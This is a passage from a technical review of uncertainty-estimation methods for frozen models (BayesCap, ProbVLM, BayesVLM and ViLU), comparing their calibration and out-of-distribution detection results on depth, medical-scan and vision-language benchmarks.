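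There is also little theoretical reason to expect the uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar photographs. BayesCap learns how large the errors are on depth maps from German roads, and nothing in its loss sets the variance for other kinds of depth map. The variance may rise if an unfamiliar photograph produces a ragged depth map resembling the bad ones in training, but it can stay low if the depth map is smooth, plausible and wrong. Yu and colleagues write that using an aleatoric estimate to indicate epistemic uncertainty "is not methodologically grounded".

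They tested this with SLURP, a different add-on network that also receives features from inside the depth model. After training it on KITTI, they checked whether pixels from indoor photographs got higher uncertainty than pixels from KITTI. The AUROC was 0.81 with a generalized Gaussian, 0.75 with a Gaussian and 0.65 with a Laplace distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty can therefore rise on unfamiliar inputs, but how much it rises depends on the choice of distribution, which is unrelated to familiarity. Their own network, designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty, reached 0.98.

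In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023) repeated the driving test and kept the unfamiliar datasets separate. They used 300 images from each and added Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated driving scenes. They also tested a newer depth model, MonoViT. Their flip test, a simple alternative, compares an image's depth map with that of its mirror image.

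| Unfamiliar images | BayesCap on Monodepth2 | BayesCap on MonoViT | Flip test on Monodepth2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes from Places365 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Indian roads | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Virtual KITTI | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

These results contradict the original test, and pooling alone cannot explain the difference, because no mixture of AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.41 gives 0.96. The AUROC of 0.41 on Indian roads means BayesCap usually assigned lower uncertainty to them than to the German roads it had trained on. On Virtual KITTI, Monodepth2's average relative error was 0.305, more than three times its error of 0.090 on KITTI, but BayesCap's uncertainty separated the two datasets no better than chance.

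Hornauer and colleagues were proposing their own method, which reconstructs the photograph from the depth model's features and reached at least 0.89 on all three datasets. They may have tuned BayesCap less carefully than its developers did. But the flip test needs no training, and it still beat BayesCap on every dataset with Monodepth2. Until someone reproduces the original 0.96, that result is weak evidence that BayesCap can warn a driver about unfamiliar roads.

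### Depth models without true depths

The 2025 study by Hornauer and colleagues instead tested whether BayesCap can identify pixels with wrong depth estimates in familiar images. They removed the most uncertain pixels from each depth map and measured how much the error of the remaining pixels fell. They then subtracted the drop achieved by removing pixels at random, so a negative score means that the uncertainty map did worse than random removal.

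On KITTI, BayesCap's score for relative error was slightly negative in all four set-ups, between −0.004 and −0.010, while the flip test scored between 0.008 and 0.019. On NYU, a dataset of indoor scenes, BayesCap scored 0.018. For root mean squared error, it scored best on NYU among the methods that work on a finished model.

The difference probably comes from the training data. The NYU model was trained with measured depths, which BayesCap could also use. The KITTI models were trained on video or images from pairs of cameras, without measured depths, so Hornauer and colleagues trained BayesCap using the model's own depth map as the target. Both parts of the loss then compare the copy with ŷ, so α and β describe how hard a depth map is to copy rather than how wrong it is. The result is a reason for caution about using BayesCap without true images, but it is only weak evidence about how BayesCap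 performs with them.

Missing depths may also have hurt BayesCap in the 2023 driving test, which used KITTI models of the same kind. But they can't be the whole explanation, because in the same study BayesCap reached AUROCs of only 0.35 and 0.40 on outdoor scenes when applied to two models trained with measured indoor depths.

### Different inputs with the same output

Because BayesCap receives only the frozen model's output, it gives the same uncertainty to any two inputs that produce the same image. For example, the frozen model might turn two T1 scans, one showing a small lesion and the other healthy tissue, into the same healthy-looking T2 scan. If the squared error at the lesion's location is 0.04 for the first patient and zero for the second, and both cases are equally common, the best variance BayesCap can learn is about 0.02 for both. If such lesions are rare, the variance is close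 to zero, and the radiologist gets no warning about the patient with the lesion.

Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their method assumes the output contains enough of the information in the input. This assumption is reasonable for super-resolution, where the enlarged photograph retains nearly everything in the small one, but less so for translation between types of scan, where the model can erase a structure. An add-on network that also received the input could avoid the problem, but it would have to learn more about the task and might need more data.

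BayesCap also works only for continuous values such as brightness or depth. Upadhyay and colleagues leave discrete predictions, such as a diagnosis or an object label, to future work. ProbVLM applies BayesCap's idea to the embeddings of a vision-language model, which are continuous.

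## ProbVLM and BayesVLM: uncertainty for frozen vision-language models

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Each encoder outputs an embedding, and training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and pushes those of other pairs apart. When searching for photographs that match a caption, CLIP ranks them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely each photograph's embedding points in the same direction as the caption's.

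The caption "a train" fits thousands of photographs, but CLIP represents it by a single point, just as it does a detailed caption that fits only one. In *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain that incomplete labels add to the problem. In COCO, a set of captioned photographs, more than 80% of the correct matches count as wrong because nobody has labelled them. A loss like CLIP's then pushes "a train" away from photographs it describes correctly.

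*ProbVLM* replaces each point with a distribution, which can be wide for a vague caption and narrow for a specific one.

### How ProbVLM works

Upadhyay and colleagues attach a small three-layer network, called an adapter, to each frozen encoder. The adapter takes an embedding z and outputs a copy ẑ, as BayesCap does with images. It also outputs the scale α and shape β of a generalized Gaussian for each dimension of z.

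The reconstruction loss treats z as a draw from the distribution around ẑ, which keeps the distribution centred on the original embedding. By itself, this loss has the same problem as BayesCap trained without true depths, because α and β describe only how hard an embedding is to copy. For example, an adapter may copy "a dog" as accurately as "a brown dog jumping over a red fence" and give both captions narrow distributions.

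The cross-modal loss therefore penalises the image adapter when its distribution gives the matching caption's embedding a low probability, and the text adapter when its distribution does the same to the matching image's embedding. A caption like "a dog" accompanies very different photographs in the training data, so its distribution must be wide to cover them all. In a test with BLIP, another vision-language model, the uncertainty tracked retrieval accuracy only when this loss had a weight above zero. Upadhyay and colleagues add that too high a weight could make the adapters reproduce the original embeddings less accurately.

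They found that the exponent β often made training unstable, so they replaced the power with an approximation:

(|ẑ − z| / α)^β ≈ 1 − β + β |ẑ − z| / α

The approximation is accurate only for errors close to α. With β = 2 and an error five times as large as α, the exact value is 25 and the approximation gives 9. The penalty now grows linearly with the error for every value of the shape parameter β, so β no longer controls how the loss treats outliers. The approximation also leaves the loss without a minimum. Raising α and β in proportion doesn't change the part that depends on the error, while the term −β falls faster than the rest of the loss rises. Training therefore needs a limit on β, such as a cap, which the derivation doesn't include. This matters because the predicted variance depends on both α and β.

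Upadhyay and colleagues also add an estimate of epistemic uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. Only the adapters use dropout, so the estimate covers uncertainty in the adapters' weights, not CLIP's.

### Retrieval accuracy at different levels of uncertainty

Nobody can observe the true distribution of an embedding, so Upadhyay and colleagues test the uncertainty through retrieval. They sort the queries into levels of uncertainty and measure Recall@1, the share of queries whose top result is a labelled match, at each level. S is the rank correlation between uncertainty level and recall, which equals −1 if recall falls with each increase in uncertainty level. R² measures how well a straight line fits the results and equals 1 for a perfect fit. The product −SR² combines the two measures, and its ideal value is 1.

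For example, recalls of 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% give a score of 1, but so do recalls of 50.2%, 50.1%, 50.0%, 49.9% and 49.8%, where the uncertainty would hardly help anyone spot a bad result. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the variances, so unlike the UCE, it can't measure whether they match the actual errors.

The paper compares ProbVLM with three alternatives. PFE* learns a Gaussian variance around each fixed embedding. PCME* trains an adapter with the loss of an earlier probabilistic retrieval model. Test-time augmentation alters the images and masks words in the captions. The table gives −SR² for adapters trained on COCO. COCO and Flickr contain everyday photographs, and CUB contains photographs of birds.

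| Search | Test data | ProbVLM with CLIP | Best alternative with CLIP | ProbVLM with BLIP | Best alternative with BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | COCO | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| | Flickr | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| | Flowers | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| | CUB | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Text to image | COCO | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| | Flickr | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
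| | Flowers | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| | CUB | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

ProbVLM leads or ties in every row of the paper's table, but its scores vary widely. With CLIP on COCO, it reaches 0.93 for image-to-text search but only 0.10 for text-to-image search. The low text-to-image score is disappointing because vague captions are a main reason for using distributions. It is also unclear which search direction the near-perfect 0.99 on Flowers belongs to, because the table lists it under text-to-image and the paper's text attributes it to image-to-text.

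Some of the variation is probably noise. With CLIP, the values of S are all multiples of 0.1, apart from rounding, as they would be if S were computed over five uncertainty levels. With five levels, an uncertainty unrelated to recall would give an S of −0.7 or lower about 12% of the time. ProbVLM's S on Flickr is −0.7 in both directions, so those two scores are weak evidence by themselves.

Missing labels also affect the score. If someone searches for "a train" and gets a correct but unlabelled photograph, Recall@1 counts it as an error. Recall can therefore be lower for vague captions even when the results are good, and a high −SR² may partly reflect this.

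ProbVLM's adapters do not change retrieval results, because Upadhyay and colleagues search with the original embeddings.

### Choosing training images and models

Upadhyay and colleagues tested two practical uses of ProbVLM's uncertainty estimates. The first was active learning, in which developers label only the most informative examples. They fine-tuned CLIP on the flower images with the highest estimated uncertainty, and for every image encoder they tried, this worked better than choosing images at random. They did not compare it with other selection strategies.

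They also used ProbVLM to choose between CLIP models fine-tuned on different datasets, without labels for the new data. For each of the four datasets, they took the models fine-tuned on the other three and picked the one with the lowest average uncertainty. This found the best model for CUB, Flickr and COCO. For Flowers, it picked a model with a Recall@1 of 47.9%, while the best model reached 49.5%.

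Three correct choices out of four is weak evidence, because random choice would do at least as well one time in nine. Always choosing the model fine-tuned on Flickr, or the COCO model when Flickr is the new dataset, gets all four right. The experiment needs more datasets to show that uncertainty adds anything beyond a preference for models trained on varied photographs.

Upadhyay and colleagues visualised the distributions by sampling embeddings from them and generating images from the samples with Stable Diffusion. Samples near the centre of a bird caption's distribution produced birds whose beaks, wings and feet varied in shape and colour, while distant samples produced distorted images. However, they retrained ProbVLM without the cross-modal loss for this experiment, so the images don't show the distributions behind the retrieval results.

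### Outside tests of ProbVLM

The strongest evidence against ProbVLM comes from Ju, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Asymmetric Uncertainty Structure of Pre-trained VLMs on the Unit Hypersphere*. They retrained ProbVLM and PFE* five times each, on CLIP and on the newer SigLIP model, and sorted the results by caption uncertainty in both directions. The table shows the average R². CC-200k is a sample of 200,000 captioned images from the web.

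| Search | Data | ProbVLM with CLIP | PFE* with CLIP | ProbVLM with SigLIP | PFE* with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | COCO | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| | Flickr | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| | CC-200k | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Text to image | COCO | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| | Flickr | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| | CC-200k | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

These search directions follow the labels in the appendix of Ju and colleagues, because their main results table swaps the two. The appendix labels match CLIP's usual Recall@1 on COCO, which is about 50% for image-to-text search and 30% for text-to-image search.

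With SigLIP, ProbVLM does worse than PFE* on every line, although PFE* is simpler and did worse in the original paper. Ju and colleagues were promoting their own method, AsymVLM, but that gave them little reason to favour PFE* over ProbVLM, and they searched the same range of learning rates for every method. ProbVLM's advantage therefore seems to depend on the underlying model.

ProbVLM does better in their results with CLIP. For text-to-image search on COCO, R² is 0.98 and recall falls at every step, so the original score of 0.10 may come from training choices or noise. But PFE* also does far better there than in the original paper, which suggests that the original comparison understated how well the alternatives perform.

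Ju and colleagues also found that ProbVLM lowers recall. On COCO, recall fell from 50.0% to 48.0% for image-to-text search and from 30.4% to 29.3% for text-to-image search. On Flickr, image-to-text recall fell from 68.0% to 64.6%. They searched with the adapter's copies of the embeddings, so a user who searches with CLIP's original embeddings avoids this loss. The loss still shows that the copies are inexact and that the distributions are centred slightly off the embeddings they describe.

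The AsymVLM paper attributes ProbVLM's weaknesses partly to geometry. CLIP compares only the directions of embeddings, so they can all be placed on a sphere of radius 1, but ProbVLM's generalized Gaussian also spreads probability off the sphere. AsymVLM uses a distribution on the sphere itself and applies it only to captions, on the grounds that text is more ambiguous than images. In a version with a normalised Gaussian, the uncertainty estimates tracked recall almost as well, but overall recall was lower. The spherical geometry may therefore matter more for retrieval than for uncertainty.

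Other researchers criticise ProbVLM's design but test their criticisms less directly. Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler (2025), in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models*, warn that networks like ProbVLM's adapters tend to be badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs or after training on little data. They instead use Gaussian processes, a statistical method in which uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Chun and colleagues object that ProbVLM is unsuitable for zero-shot classification because it trains only on small caption datasets. In this task, CLIP picks the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a ferret", best matches an image, without training on labelled examples. Their alternative, ProLIP, learns distributions from the start and reaches 74.6% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, but it needs a billion-scale training dataset.

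Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) argue in *ViLU* that ProbVLM overlooks the similarity between image and text, which determines CLIP's answer. A distribution around a caption doesn't directly measure how likely the top class is to be wrong. BayesVLM addresses this by calculating the uncertainty of the similarity.

### How BayesVLM works

Baumann and colleagues, including Akata and ProbVLM co-author Karthik, presented BayesVLM at ICLR 2026. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, meaning how precisely the training data determined CLIP's weights, and it does not train an adapter.

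It does this with a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. The width depends on how sharply the training loss curves there. For a single weight, the variance is

1 / (c + λ)

where c is the curvature of the loss and λ expresses a prior preference for small weights. With λ = 1, a curvature of 99 gives a variance of 0.01, because even a small change to the weight would fit the data much worse. A curvature of 3 gives 0.25, because many values fit the data almost equally well.

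CLIP has too many weights to do this for all of them, so Baumann and colleagues apply it only to the last layer of each encoder, a matrix that projects the encoder's features into the shared space. They estimate the curvature from 327,000 image-text pairs and scale it up to represent a larger dataset, using a factor chosen on ImageNet's labelled validation images. They also treat the image and text matrices as independent, although they were trained together.

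Uncertain weights produce an uncertain embedding, whose variance is small if the encoder's features for an input are common in the sample of training data and large if they are rare. This gives BayesVLM a theoretical basis, which BayesCap lacks, for assigning higher uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs. However, BayesVLM does not model uncertainty in the encoder layers below the last one, so an unfamiliar image that produces familiar features can still get a low variance.

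BayesVLM then calculates the mean m and variance v of the cosine similarity between an image and each caption, using a formula instead of random samples. CLIP normally multiplies each similarity by a factor t and converts the results into probabilities. BayesVLM replaces the scaled similarity with

t m / √(1 + π t² v / 8)

Suppose t is 100 and an image has similarities of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.27 to "dog". CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95%. If both similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02, the formula lowers this to 87%. The calculation adds less than 5% to the running time of a small CLIP model.

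### Calibration of class probabilities

Baumann and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It works like the UCE, but it groups predictions by the probability the model assigns to its chosen class, then compares each group's average probability with its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of 100 predictions and gets 80 right, the gap is 10 percentage points.

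The main alternative is temperature scaling, which divides all of CLIP's scores by one number, also fitted on ImageNet's validation images. A number above 1 makes every prediction less confident, but the method can't treat unfamiliar images differently.

| Dataset | CLIP | Temperature scaling | BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.59 | 5.51 | 4.22 |
| Food-101 | 3.91 | 4.74 | 1.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
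| CIFAR-100 | 6.31 | 3.07 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.20 | 4.80 | 1.78 |
| UCF101 | 11.52 | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| SUN397 | 8.71 | 2.67 | 2.06 |

BayesVLM has the lowest ECE on all seven datasets, averaging 2.3, compared with 3.8 for temperature scaling and 6.2 for CLIP. Its largest improvement over CLIP is on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, but temperature scaling gives almost the same improvement. Another table in the paper lists BayesVLM's ECE on UCF101 as 3.77, which would make it slightly worse than temperature scaling. BayesVLM's advantage is clearer on Food-101 and ImageNet-R, where temperature scaling worsens calibration or barely improves it.

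The two methods are much closer on negative log predictive density, which penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability. BayesVLM is slightly better on four datasets and slightly worse on three, so its advantage is mostly in how well average confidence matches accuracy.

Using its variances to select training examples for active learning also worked better than selecting at random or by CLIP's own class probabilities on most of the image collections tested. On two collections, a targeted version of selection by class probabilities reached similar accuracy, but the resulting model was more overconfident when wrong.

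Estimating the curvature requires training data, which many companies keep private. Baumann and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate with a different public dataset. The ECE improved on five of the seven datasets but rose from 2.06 to 3.89 on SUN397, a dataset of scene images, so temperature scaling would be better there.

The main BayesVLM experiments leave out ProbVLM because it needs extra training, and Ju and colleagues leave out BayesVLM because it gives no single uncertainty value for an embedding, so neither study shows which method is better. The methods also measure different things. The caption "a dog" is ambiguous but very common in training data, so ProbVLM should give it a high uncertainty and BayesVLM a low one.

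### Detecting wrong answers

Lafon and colleagues tested whether BayesVLM can identify images that CLIP misclassifies. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.815, hardly better than the 0.808 from using CLIP's probability for the chosen class. On EuroSAT, satellite images that CLIP classifies correctly only 36% of the time, BayesVLM raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.74. Their own method, ViLU, reached 0.895 on ImageNet.

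ViLU has a large advantage in this comparison because it trains on labelled examples of CLIP's successes and failures from the same dataset. When Lafon and colleagues instead trained it on general web images and tested it on twelve other datasets, its average false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% was 68.6%, barely better than the 70.5% from CLIP's own probabilities. Their other results imply a rate of about 65% for BayesVLM on the same datasets. BayesVLM may therefore be the better choice for someone without labelled examples, but at this setting it still raises false alarms on about two thirds of CLIP's correct predictions.
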